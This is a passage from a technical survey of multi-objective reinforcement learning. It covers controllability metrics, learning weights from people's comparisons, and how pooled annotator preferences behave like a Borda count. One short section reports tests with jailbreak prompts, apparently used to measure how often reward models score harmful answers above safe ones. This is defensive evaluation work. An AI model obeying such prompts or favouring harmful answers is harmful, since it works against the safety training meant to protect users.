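Hypervolume doesn't measure which weights produced which behaviour, so an agent that ignores its weights can score higher than one that follows them. Suppose a second robot chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss for every user, which gives everyone (5, 5) on average. Measured from (0, 0), its hypervolume is 25, against 17 for a robot that obeys its users, even though its achieved utility is 5 and the obedient robot's is 7. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that hypervolume favours the centre of objective space and depends heavily on the reference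 point. Measured from (−2, −2), the obedient robot scores higher, with 57 against 49.

Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring solutions lie. For each objective, the researcher sorts the returns and squares the gaps between neighbours, then adds up the squares for all objectives and divides by the number of gaps along one objective. A low score is supposed to be good because users can then choose between finely spaced trade-offs. The set {A, B} scores 8² + 8² = 128. But an agent that ignores its weights, and whose returns differ only by chance between tests, scores almost zero.

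Expected utility counts the best behaviour in the set even when the user gets a different one. Achieved utility, which the MORL-FB scores and those of Bonin and colleagues use, avoids this problem, but it depends on general competence as well as obedience. A robot with a single policy worth (8, 8) would achieve 8 for every user, more than the obedient robot's 7, even though its weight input has no effect. Subtracting achieved utility from expected utility doesn't isolate obedience either. The difference is 4 for the robot that always chooses wrongly, but zero for any robot with only one behaviour.

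Cosine similarity, which PD-MORL uses in training, compares the direction of each weight vector with that of the returns it produced. *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports significantly better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues, who list this paper among the studies that measured controllability by cosine similarity, object that the score has no sign. At equal weights, A and B both score 0.78, so the score doesn't show whether the robot favoured speed or energy saving too much.

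Aligning the direction of the returns with the weights can also be the wrong target. For a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), A has the highest weighted return of the robot's three policies, and its returns have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the weights. C = (4, 4) has a higher similarity, 0.98, although no set of weights gives it the highest weighted return. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto fronts don't always line up with the weight vectors, so PD-MORL remaps the weights before it compares directions.

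### Weights as prices and weights as targets

Some researchers want the returns to match the weights. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the weights at the start of the prompt and train a single language model to maximise the weighted rewards while keeping the average reward vector close to the weight vector. They add a penalty when the mean squared difference between the two vectors exceeds a threshold. The penalty pushes a reward up if it is below its weight and down if it is above. He and colleagues accept lowering some rewards because they think a higher reward isn't always what a user wants.

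They illustrate the idea with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Agents trained on the weighted sum tended to let one activity dominate, while their method produced mixtures close to the requested proportions. They count such dominance as a failure to follow the weights. But if the weights are prices, putting nearly all the effort into the more valuable activity may be what the user asked for, just as the delivery robot should run A at both 0.6 and 0.9. A user who enters 0.6 needs to know whether the system will treat it as a price or a target.

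### Measuring the response to each weight

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the desired changes in behaviour. For objective d, they write it as

controllability of d = average over w of f( w, V(π_w) )

where V(π_w) is the return vector that the agent produces under w, and f measures the quality of the match for that objective. Adding up the objectives gives an overall score. The response should be predictable, meaning that returns depend on the weights in a structured way, and distinguishable, meaning that different weights lead to measurably different returns.

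The definition leaves f open, and the proposed choice is rank correlation. To compute Spearman's version, the researcher runs the agent under many weight vectors, ranks the runs by the weight on one objective and again by the return on that objective, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the return always rises with the weight, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means no consistent tendency either way. Kendall's version takes the number of pairs of runs in which the run with the higher weight has the higher return, subtracts the number in which it has the lower return and, if there are no ties, divides by the total number of pairs.

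They recommend Spearman's version when returns should be roughly proportional to the weights, because it accounts for how far apart the ranks are. That reason is weak because neither version can detect proportionality. Returns of 1, 2 and 1,000 have the same ranks as returns of 1, 2 and 3.

### Testing agents that never see the weights

A useful measure should at least separate an agent that responds to its weights from one that can't. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this on three games:

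- Tetris, with rewards for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once
- Snake, where many snakes share a grid, with rewards for eating food and the remains of other snakes and a penalty for collisions
- a simplified multiplayer battle arena, with rewards for experience and for destroying towers and a penalty for dying

They compared ordinary PPO with two versions of multi-objective PPO. One version receives the weights as input. The other trains on the same kind of weighted objective, but its network doesn't receive the weights, so it learns one compromise for all users. They trained 30 agents of each type on each game and kept the best, judged by success at the game and by return under equal weights. Then they tested the chosen agents in 30 batches of episodes, giving the weight-conditioned agent a different weight vector in each batch.

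| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (×10⁻³) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | PPO | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| | Multi-objective, no weights | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| | Multi-objective, with weights | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| | Multi-objective, no weights | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| | Multi-objective, with weights | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
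| Tetris | PPO | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| | Multi-objective, no weights | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| | Multi-objective, with weights | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

PPO had the largest hypervolume and the highest expected utility in two of the three games, although it can't respond to weights. The weight-conditioned agent scored better on cosine similarity in two games, but by less than the standard deviation, and tied in Snake. Its sparsity score was by far the worst in all three games.

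The rank correlations for the weight-conditioned agent were far more informative:

| Game | Spearman correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Battle arena | Avoiding death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | Food −0.16, remains −0.66, avoiding collisions 0.96 |
| Tetris | Clearing lines 0.87, quick drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

In Tetris, all three weights had the intended effect. In a separate demonstration, the researchers moved all the weight onto rotation halfway through a game, and after a short lag the agent rotated pieces much more often. In Snake, one weight worked almost perfectly, one had no clear effect and one had the opposite of the intended effect. Averaging the three Snake correlations would give 0.05 and hide these differences, which is a good reason to report each objective separately.

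They left the correlations blank for the other two agents, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the weights. Such an agent would by chance have a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of tests with 30 weight vectors. The scores for towers and food fall inside that range. Each row describes one selected agent, so the results show what the measure can detect, but not how controllable multi-objective PPO usually is.

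They also don't show that users would be better off with the controllable agent. In the battle arena, PPO's returns hardly varied, so its achieved utility was probably close to its expected utility of 2.31. The weight-conditioned agent's achieved utility can't exceed 1.69. On average, users would probably get more of what they want from PPO, even though it doesn't adjust to their preferences.

### When an obedient agent scores badly

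Even a delivery robot that makes the best choice for every weight vector gets a Spearman's rank correlation of only 0.87, because its speed return is always either 1 or 9, which creates ties. If energy is recorded in the smaller units, the robot switches from B to A at a weight of 0.91 and the correlation falls to 0.50, though its choices are still the best ones. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also found plateaus in some of their games, where raising a weight beyond a certain value had no further effect. A plateau may mean that the agent failed to learn, or that no higher return is possible in the environment.

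Objectives that increase together cause a different problem. Suppose a robot has separate objectives for speed and parcels delivered, and driving faster always delivers more parcels. One user gives parcels a weight of 0.6 and energy saving 0.4. Another gives parcels 0.2, speed 0.7 and energy saving 0.1. The second user should get more parcels despite giving them a lower weight, because that user's weights for speed and parcels add up to 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the first user.

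A fairer test raises one weight while keeping the others in the same proportions. An agent that always maximises the weighted sum will get at least as much of the objective whose weight went up as it did before. Rescaling the new weights so that only the raised one differs from its old value doesn't change which policy is best. Switching from the old policy to the new one can't increase the weighted sum under the old weights or decrease it under the rescaled ones. Since only one weight differs, the new policy must get at least as much of that objective.

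The correlation of −0.66 in Snake came from weight vectors spread over the whole range, so by itself it doesn't prove that the agent failed to follow its weights. The researchers suspect the reward design, and the reward values support this. Eating remains earns 0.01, eating food earns 0.1 and a collision earns −1. With a weight of 0.8 on remains and 0.1 on each of the others, food is still worth more than remains, and one collision cancels the reward from eating remains more than a dozen times. Raising the weight on remains may therefore change behaviour mainly by lowering the other two weights.

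### When a responsive agent is far from the front

A poor agent can also have a high rank correlation. Suppose a robot's returns are (w, 1 − w) when the weight on speed is w. Both correlations are 1, higher than the perfect robot's 0.87, but its achieved utility is 0.67 instead of 7.

He and colleagues report a comparable case with language models. They ranked answers by the balance between the answers' rewards for humour and helpfulness, and compared this ranking with the order of the weights. Their own method and Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of models trained separately for each objective, both scored a perfect Kendall correlation of 1.00. Their method had a hypervolume of 14.2, while Rewarded Soups had 6.1, the lowest of the four methods.

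Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built a benchmark that reports both kinds of score. The agent runs a simulated city and allocates resources such as water, food and labour to competing demands, changing production by one unit per step. The 19 problems range from two demands with a smooth front to 100 demands and 100 resources, and include fronts with dents, gaps and sudden jumps in reward. The benchmark uses three measures:

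- hypervolume, as a fraction of the best possible where that can be calculated
- the proportion of non-dominated solutions, which is the share of the agent's results that none of its other results dominates
- the ordering score, which averages Spearman's correlation over all objectives and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means no relationship

Under the middle measure, a dominated result means the user could have done better by entering weights other than their own. But the measure compares the agent's results only with each other, so the robot that always chooses wrongly between A and B would get a perfect score.

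The researchers compared four methods on the 16 smaller problems, with five runs each. On one problem with randomly generated objectives, Pareto set learning reached 92% of the best possible hypervolume and their own PPO method reached 90%, but Pareto set learning had an ordering score of 0.65 and the PPO method 0.92, which correspond to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.8. On a hard problem with five objectives and sparse rewards, PD-MORL had the highest ordering score, 0.84, but reached only 1.3% of the best possible hypervolume.

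On the three largest problems, Jiang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two graph networks, which represent the links between resources and demands directly. The table shows the ordinary network and the graph network with the larger hypervolume, given in millions:

| Problem | Ordinary: hypervolume | Ordinary: ordering | Graph: hypervolume | Graph: ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 | 0.86 | 14.2 | 0.67 |
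| 6b | 4.2 | 0.87 | 14.6 | 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9 | 0.82 | 33.7 | 0.54 |

The graph network found much better trade-offs, but its behaviour followed the weights less closely. On problem 6c, its ordering score corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.08. Users might still prefer it if it does better on every objective. Average scores under the training formula would help to show whether they should. Neither network was reliable, since at least 80% of the results from each were dominated by another result from the same agent.

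## Can the weights be learned from people's choices?

An agent that follows its weight vector perfectly still fails a user who enters the wrong weights. Few people could say whether speed should count 0.6 or 0.7, and the number means something different whenever an engineer changes the units. As Roijers and colleagues argued, people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to judge hypothetical trade-offs. A designer can therefore show a user pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and work out the weights from the answers. This also solves the problem with units, because a courier who prefers policy A to policy B does so whatever units the engineer uses for energy, and the fitted weight adjusts to the scale.

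### From choices to a weight vector

The usual link between choices and weights is the Bradley–Terry model, which direct preference optimisation also relies on. The chance that a user chooses option i over option j rises with i's advantage in weighted return:

chance of choosing i over j = σ( k · [ w · V(i) − w · V(j) ] )

Here σ is the same function as in direct preference optimisation, V(i) is option i's return vector, and k measures how consistently the user picks the better option. At k = 0 the user picks at random, with equal probability for each option.

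For the delivery robot, A = (9, 1) scores 16w − 8 higher than B = (1, 9) when the weight on speed is w. With k = 1, a user whose weight is 0.6 scores A 1.6 higher and chooses it 83% of the time. The designer estimates w by finding the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Ten answers about A and B would determine this user's weight to within about 0.1, and a hundred to within about 0.03.

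That calculation assumes that the designer knows k. A less consistent user with k = 0.5 and a weight of 0.7 would also choose A over B 83% of the time, so the designer can't tell a weak preference from careless answers using this pair alone. Adding C = (4, 4) helps because the first user would choose A over C 86% of the time and the second 79%.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, give a theory of this kind of inference. They call it multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning because it infers the reward behind choices. Their algorithm estimates only the weights, although they present the method as recovering a hidden vector reward. It starts from the return vectors of the compared policies, so somebody must already have defined the objectives. It also needs the environment's transition probabilities.

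According to the theorem, on the order of d/ε² comparisons are enough to estimate the weights for d objectives to within ε, provided that the differences between compared options point in d independent directions. Halving the error would then take four times as many comparisons. The printed proof supports only d/ε⁴, which means halving the error would take sixteen times as many, because it bounds the error in the weights by the square root of the error in the loss and then drops the square root. Standard results on logistic regression do give the d/ε² rate when the compared options vary enough, so the theorem can probably be repaired.

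The algorithm fits several weight vectors to different samples of the answers, then plans for many weight vectors in the range they span. In a test on a simulated thermostat, the artificial user's weights were 0.3 for saving energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. A single logistic regression was almost exactly as accurate, but the full algorithm also provides a choice of policies around the estimate.

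An error of that size is tolerable if the user's priorities are a weighted sum. The delivery robot's user would lose at most about 1.1 points of weighted return, and only if the true weight were close to 0.5, where A and B are almost equally good.

### When no weighting fits

A user might choose C over both A and B, perhaps because an empty battery and a very late parcel are both unacceptable. C scores 4 at every weight. It beats A, which scores 8w + 1, only when w is below 0.375, and beats B, which scores 9 − 8w, only when w is above 0.625, so no weight vector is consistent with both choices.

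A fitting program still returns a weight. With k = 1, the two choices are most probable at w = 0.5, but even there the model gives each a 27% chance, worse than a coin toss. At that weight A and B tie on 5, so an agent choosing among the three policies runs A or B, the two options that the user rejected. Asking the same questions a hundred times would not change the estimate. If the program also fits k, the best value is zero, which means the model predicts random answers even though the person is perfectly consistent.

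Allowing negative weights makes the problem worse. With a weight of −1 on both objectives, C scores −8 and A and B each score −10, which is consistent with both choices. But a slow and wasteful robot, with returns of (0, 0), then scores 0, which is higher than all three.

The scoring rule is at fault. Scoring each policy by its worse objective would rank C first, as would Tchebycheff scoring with equal weights. A designer could fit a rule of that kind to the user's answers instead, but would first have to suspect the problem. Checking whether the fitted model predicts new answers better than chance would reveal the problem here, provided C is among the options. An agent trained on weighted sums might produce only A and B. The user would then pick each about half the time, and w = 0.5 would look like an excellent fit.

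Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that people's preferences are often nonlinear or lexicographic and that their framework can't capture these.

### When a language model writes the objectives

Fitting weights requires a list of objectives, and writing a reward function for each one takes expertise. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, AAAI 2026) proposes having a language model write these functions. The total reward is their weighted sum, with the weights learned from human comparisons. The program estimates only a handful of numbers, which a person can read, instead of the parameters of a reward network.

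Training begins with a policy for equal weights, then alternates between refitting the weights and updating the policy. Each update combines the ordinary policy gradient with a direction that runs along the Pareto front. On the front itself, improving one objective worsens another, so this direction can at best avoid needless losses there, although Liu and colleagues describe it as safe for every sub-reward.

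On two simulated robot-arm tasks, opening a window and unlocking a door, the method learned faster than Text2Reward, which also has a language model write rewards. It nearly matched expert-designed rewards on those tasks and beat them on a harder one, opening a cabinet. These results are success rates, so they show that the combined rewards were good for training, but not that the weights matched anyone's priorities, since everyone would want the same outcome in these tasks.

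The approach also depends on having a complete list of sub-rewards. For example, if fast driving is noisy and no sub-reward covers noise, comparisons from a user who dislikes noise will lower the weight on speed. The robot will then avoid a fast, quiet route that this user would have liked.

### Learning the objectives from comparisons

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) take the weights as given and learn the vector reward instead. A teacher sees two short segments of behaviour and a weight vector, and says which segment is better under those weights or that neither is. A network predicts one reward per objective for every state and action, and is trained on the teacher's answers using a Bradley–Terry model of the weighted sums of its predictions. Envelope Q-learning then trains a weight-conditioned policy on the predicted rewards. As new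 answers arrive, the algorithm updates the network and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

The questions have to use different weights. If they all used equal weights, a network that assigned A the values (5, 5) would fit the answers as well as one that assigned it (9, 1), because both average 5. A question with a speed weight of 0.8 separates them, because A then scores 5 under the first network and 7.4 under the second. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *LEMUR* that each answer constrains only one weighted combination of the objectives, so their method varies the weights a little from question to question.

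Mu and colleagues prove that a teacher of this kind can identify the Pareto front. Comparing all policies under every weight vector on a fine grid finds the whole front if it is convex. For a front with dents, it is enough to ask about one objective at a time. If the teacher reports that A is faster than C and that C saves more energy than A, neither dominates the other, and C stays on the list. The proofs assume that:

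- the teacher can compare any two segments, however long, under any weights
- the answers are transitive and don't change over time
- a bounded true vector reward lies behind the answers
- the best policy for any weight vector is also best for all sufficiently similar ones

The last assumption fails at weights where the best policy changes. For the delivery robot, A is a best policy at w = 0.5 but not at 0.49. If the assumption held everywhere, one policy would be best for all users and there would be no conflict to resolve. A weaker assumption is enough for the proof. The grid must be fine enough to include some weight vector for each policy worth finding, and it must exclude weights of zero, which let dominated policies tie for best. The result about dents applies to a procedure that compares every policy with every other. The algorithm that Mu and colleagues actually run maximises weighted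 sums, so it does not favour C.

In the tests, the comparisons came from a scripted teacher, a program that computes each answer from the true rewards and never makes mistakes. The baseline was envelope Q-learning trained on those true rewards. Learning from comparisons achieved about the same utility as the baseline on Deep Sea Treasure and the fruit tree task, but its hypervolume was lower on a third small task, gathering gold and gems. It achieved higher utility than the baseline on an energy-storage task and a simulated three-lane highway.

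Mu and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of comparisons, but the scripted answers contain no information that the true rewards lack. The learned rewards may instead have been easier to train on. On the highway, the agent trained with the true rewards improved, then collapsed and recovered slowly, which suggests unstable training.

Real users would struggle to answer the questions in place of the script. Each round requires 3,000 answers, because 300 pairs of segments are each compared under 10 weight vectors. At ten seconds per answer, a round would take more than eight hours. The questions are also strange, because users have to judge each pair under exact weights. Someone who can't say whether speed should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 is unlikely to know which of two drives is better when the weight is 0.63.

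### What "I can't say" tells the learner

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) make that objection in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* and ask much less of the user. The user sees two behaviours, with no weights, and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

Finding two options equally good is different from being unable to compare them. A user who finds A and C equally good would choose C if it improved slightly, but one who can't compare them may still be unable to choose, because A is still faster and C still saves more energy.

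Most earlier work, including *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, treats "I can't say" as an error and discards the answer. This removes the cases in which the objectives conflict. If a user picks an option only when it is better in every respect, the remaining data fit every weight vector equally well and don't show that there is more than one objective.

Recording the answer as a tie, as Mu and colleagues do, instead implies a precise trade-off that the user never expressed. In a Bradley–Terry model, a tie between A and B implies a speed weight of 0.5, a tie between A and C implies 0.375, and a tie between B and C implies 0.625. A user who can't choose between any two of the three therefore seems to have three different speed weights at once.

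Drago and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that indecision carries information. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the conflict between options is greater, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to pick. The theory doesn't account for more mundane reasons for saying "I can't say", such as a confusing video.

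### Why the loss cannot be convex

Drago and colleagues set three requirements for any model that predicts the four answers from the difference between two options. The most likely answer should be a preference for one option if it is better on every objective by a large enough margin, "equally good" if the options are identical, and "incomparable" if each is far better than the other on some objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet all three requirements and have a convex loss for every answer. When a loss is convex, any local minimum that training reaches is the best fit.

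In the proof, the difference between two options varies along a straight line. The line runs through A minus B, which is (8, −8), and B minus A, which is (−8, 8), with the difference between two identical options halfway between them. Far out in both directions, "incomparable" must be the likeliest answer, so its loss stays bounded at both ends. A convex function that stays bounded in both directions along a line is constant, so the chance of "incomparable" is the same everywhere on the line. The chances of the two clear preferences are constant for the same reason. Since the four chances add up to one, the chance of "equally good" is constant too, so it can't be the likeliest answer in the middle if "incomparable" is likelier at both ends.

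In practice, training may stop at a fit that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues bound how far such a fit can be from the user's true answering pattern. One part of the bound shrinks as answers accumulate, but another is proportional to how often the user says "incomparable" and doesn't shrink. For two objectives, they show how to find the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems. The result matters less when the reward model is a neural network, since the loss isn't convex in its parameters anyway.

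### A Bradley–Terry model with four answers

Their own model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Let δ be the difference between the two options' utility vectors, which have one entry per objective:

- first is better: half the sum of δ's entries
- second is better: minus half that sum
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ times the spread of δ, plus a constant β

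The spread is the length of the vector after subtracting the average entry from each entry. For two objectives it is |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2. With one objective and the last two answers ruled out, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The model has no separate weights, so a user who cares more about speed has larger utilities for speed.

For the robot, we use the return vectors as utilities, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. A against B has a sum of zero and a spread of 11.3, so the model predicts "incomparable" 98% of the time. For C against A, it predicts "incomparable" 75% of the time and "C is better" less than 2%. The model therefore suits a user who can't decide between extremes and compromises, but not the earlier user who firmly prefers C. It gives that user's choices a far lower probability than the ordinary model's 27%.

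Another defect is that, with four or more objectives, no value of γ meets the three requirements and also guarantees that a clear preference is more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option dominates the other. This is because the spread measures how much the differences vary in size, even when they all have the same sign.

### Different rewards behind the same answers

Once the model has learned a utility vector for each behaviour, an ordinary multi-objective algorithm can compute the Pareto front. But several sets of utilities can explain every answer equally well and still have different fronts. The model depends only on the sum of the utilities and on γ times their spread, so any change that preserves these two quantities leaves the model's fit to the data the same.

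One such change shrinks the conflict between objectives and raises γ to compensate. Moving every entry four-fifths of the way towards its vector's average, while raising γ from 0.5 to 2.5, gives:

| Policy | True utilities | Learned utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | (5.8, 4.2) |
| B | (1, 9) | (4.2, 5.8) |
| C | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

All four answers keep their probabilities for every pair, but A and B now dominate C, so C drops off the front. Extreme policies can drop off too. A policy worth (9.5, 0) is truly the best of the four for speed weights above two-thirds, but its learned utilities are (5.7, 3.8), which A dominates.

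The designer has to choose γ because it can't be inferred from people's answers. Drago and colleagues advise setting it too high rather than too low. If γ is too high and there are two objectives, every policy that is best for some weights on the learned utilities is also best for some weights on the true ones, although other policies that are best for the true utilities may be lost. If γ is too low, the learned utilities make the objectives seem to conflict more than they do, and a user who asks only for speed may get a policy worth (9, 0) when (9, 1) is available.

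With two objectives, the only other ambiguity, apart from constants added to an objective, is which objective is which. With three or more, there are infinitely many alternatives even if γ is exactly right, because rotating the utility vectors around the line where all values are equal changes neither their sums nor their spreads. For example, if quietness is the robot's third objective, it might have two policies, Q = (4, 4, 4) and R = (3, 6, 6), neither of which dominates the other. A half-turn replaces each entry with twice the vector's average minus that entry, which leaves Q unchanged and turns R into (7, 4, 4). R now dominates Q, so Q is no longer on the front, and a user who puts all the weight on speed gets R, which is actually the slower policy.

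The policy that is best for the unweighted sum of the objectives stays the same under all these changes. If γ is not too low, policies chosen with nearly equal weights are also Pareto-optimal under the true utilities. For three objectives and any weights, no other policy can beat the chosen one on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, only the results for equal and nearly equal weights still hold.

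Part of the ambiguity is specific to this model. Someone who answered strictly by dominance would call R and Q incomparable but prefer (7, 4, 4) to Q, and those two answers would distinguish the cases. Drago and colleagues still conjecture that four answers can identify only a few objectives under any model.

They illustrated the problem on a grid of 25 cells, using 5,000 comparisons from an artificial user who followed their model exactly. With two objectives, reaching a target and staying in the top row, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones apart from added constants. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the other two learned rewards also included penalties for obstacles, and the reward for the top row was also positive at the target.

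Asking about one named objective at a time removes the rotations. Asking "Which of these is faster?" requires no numerical weights and ties one learned reward to speed. In a small trial, Adikari and colleagues were the two teachers. One judged videos of a simulated running robot by how fast it moved forward, and the other by how calm and effortless it looked. Each compared 200 pairs in under 30 minutes, and training on the two sets separately produced clearly different gaits, one with long bounding strides and the other in a low crouch. The teachers knew the method and the task, so outsiders may need more time or give noisier answers.

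Answers of this kind give no information about how much each objective should count. Adikari and colleagues' algorithm trains a set of policies with different weights on the learned rewards and lets the user pick one, rather than trying to learn the weights from feedback. Someone who prefers C could then choose it directly if it is in the set, but training on weighted sums doesn't ensure that it will be.

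## Whose preference does the agent serve?

Inferring a user's weights, or letting the user pick from a set of policies, gives that user only one of the many decisions that shape an agent's behaviour. Other people make the rest, and some of those affected make none:

- the designer picks the objectives and their units
- annotators compare examples of behaviour
- the operator runs the finished system for customers and sets its default weights
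- the user may be able to change those weights
- affected people live with the results and have no input

### Following one robot from design to delivery

Suppose a robotics company designs the delivery robot, a courier firm operates it and customers use it. The designer chooses speed and energy saving as objectives and leaves out noise. One policy, D = (8, 1), takes a quiet route and is nearly as fast as A = (9, 1). A dominates D on the two objectives, so keeping D improves neither of them. A customer who would give up one unit of speed for quiet can try every weight from 0 to 1 without getting D.

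The designer also records energy in the smaller units, so a customer in a hurry has to raise the weight on speed above 0.91 to get A. If the courier firm caps that weight at 0.9 to save on charging, every customer gets the slow policy, even those who set the weight to its maximum.

Later the company adds courtesy to pedestrians as a third objective. No sensor measures courtesy, so annotators compare video clips, and most think a robot should beep before it passes someone. A customer who finds the beeping rude can't fix this by changing the weights, because raising the weight on courtesy causes more beeping, while lowering it reduces the beeping but also makes the robot less careful in other ways. Pedestrians and people who live along the route can't set the weights at all.

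An agent can therefore be perfectly controllable and still lack the behaviour its user wants.

Some developers now write down whose wishes come first. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic ranks itself above operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and operators above users. The order isn't strict. Operators can change Claude's defaults and limit what users may change, but they may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider people who give it no instructions. The ranking concerns instructions, so it leaves out annotators, although their comparisons of answers can shape a model before any operator or user sees it.

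### What happens when comparisons are pooled

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that such a model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. The paper's theory covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was.

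Suppose ten annotators compare three answers, X, Y and Z. The table, which regroups an example from one of the paper's proofs, shows what each answer is worth to them:

| Answer | Six people | Three people | One person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone picks the answer worth more to them. X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 60%, while Y beats Z in 90%. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against all the answers, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win:

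- X: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- Y: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- Z: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33

The reward model scores Y highest, even though a majority prefers X to each of the others and X's average value is more than twice Y's. The model gives Y a 54% chance of beating X, although X won 60% of the comparisons between them.

This follows from how the Bradley–Terry model fits data. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed win rates. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, and so a higher total. The scores therefore rank the answers by their total wins.

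The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, so a deployed reward model will follow the Borda count only approximately. The Borda count and the average value give the same ranking if people's disagreements are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

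In the example, whoever chooses the answers to compare can decide the winner. Without Z, X would beat Y by 60% to 40%. Annotators can also gain by lying. If two of the six people who like X best claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 0.53 and X would win.

Comparisons don't record how much people care, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from a mention and the other 20% gain 20, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average but loses four comparisons out of five.

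No method of fitting anonymous comparisons can solve this in general. Suppose switching to a new answer is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The average gain is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but both populations split evenly between the two answers, so their comparisons look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, however, that counting the strength of preferences could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

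Pooling comparisons made for different objectives has similar effects. The researchers trained reward models on comparisons for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or for both without marking which objective each comparison was for. They tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
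|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled, predicting a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show their remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates disagreement in the data. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, but scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did. This takes the strongest objection into account without identifying who made it, and it more than halved the rate of harmful choices.

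### Alternatives to one pooled reward

One alternative is to infer a separate reward for each user. Adikari and colleagues describe variational preference learning, which infers a short code for each user from a few of that user's comparisons and feeds it to a shared reward model. If one customer gives speed a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the first can have policy A and the second policy B, which are the policies they prefer, and each gets a weighted return of 7.4. This works only if each customer has their own run. If both parcels are on the same robot, one policy has to serve both customers, and their personal rewards don't determine which policy to use.

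Another approach protects whoever does worst. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe two ways to do this. The generalised Gini function sorts people's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Nash social welfare multiplies the scores together and takes the root, which gives their geometric mean. For the two customers sharing a robot, with Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the rules give:

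| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Nash social welfare | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Lowest score only | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4 |

Only the strictest rule selects the compromise policy C. So "protect the worst-off" covers rules that give different results even with two people and three policies, and somebody has to choose which rule to use.

All of these rules except Nash welfare also depend on the scale of each person's scores. Multiplying one customer's scores by ten could change the ranking under the other rules, but not under Nash welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that any comparison of value between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

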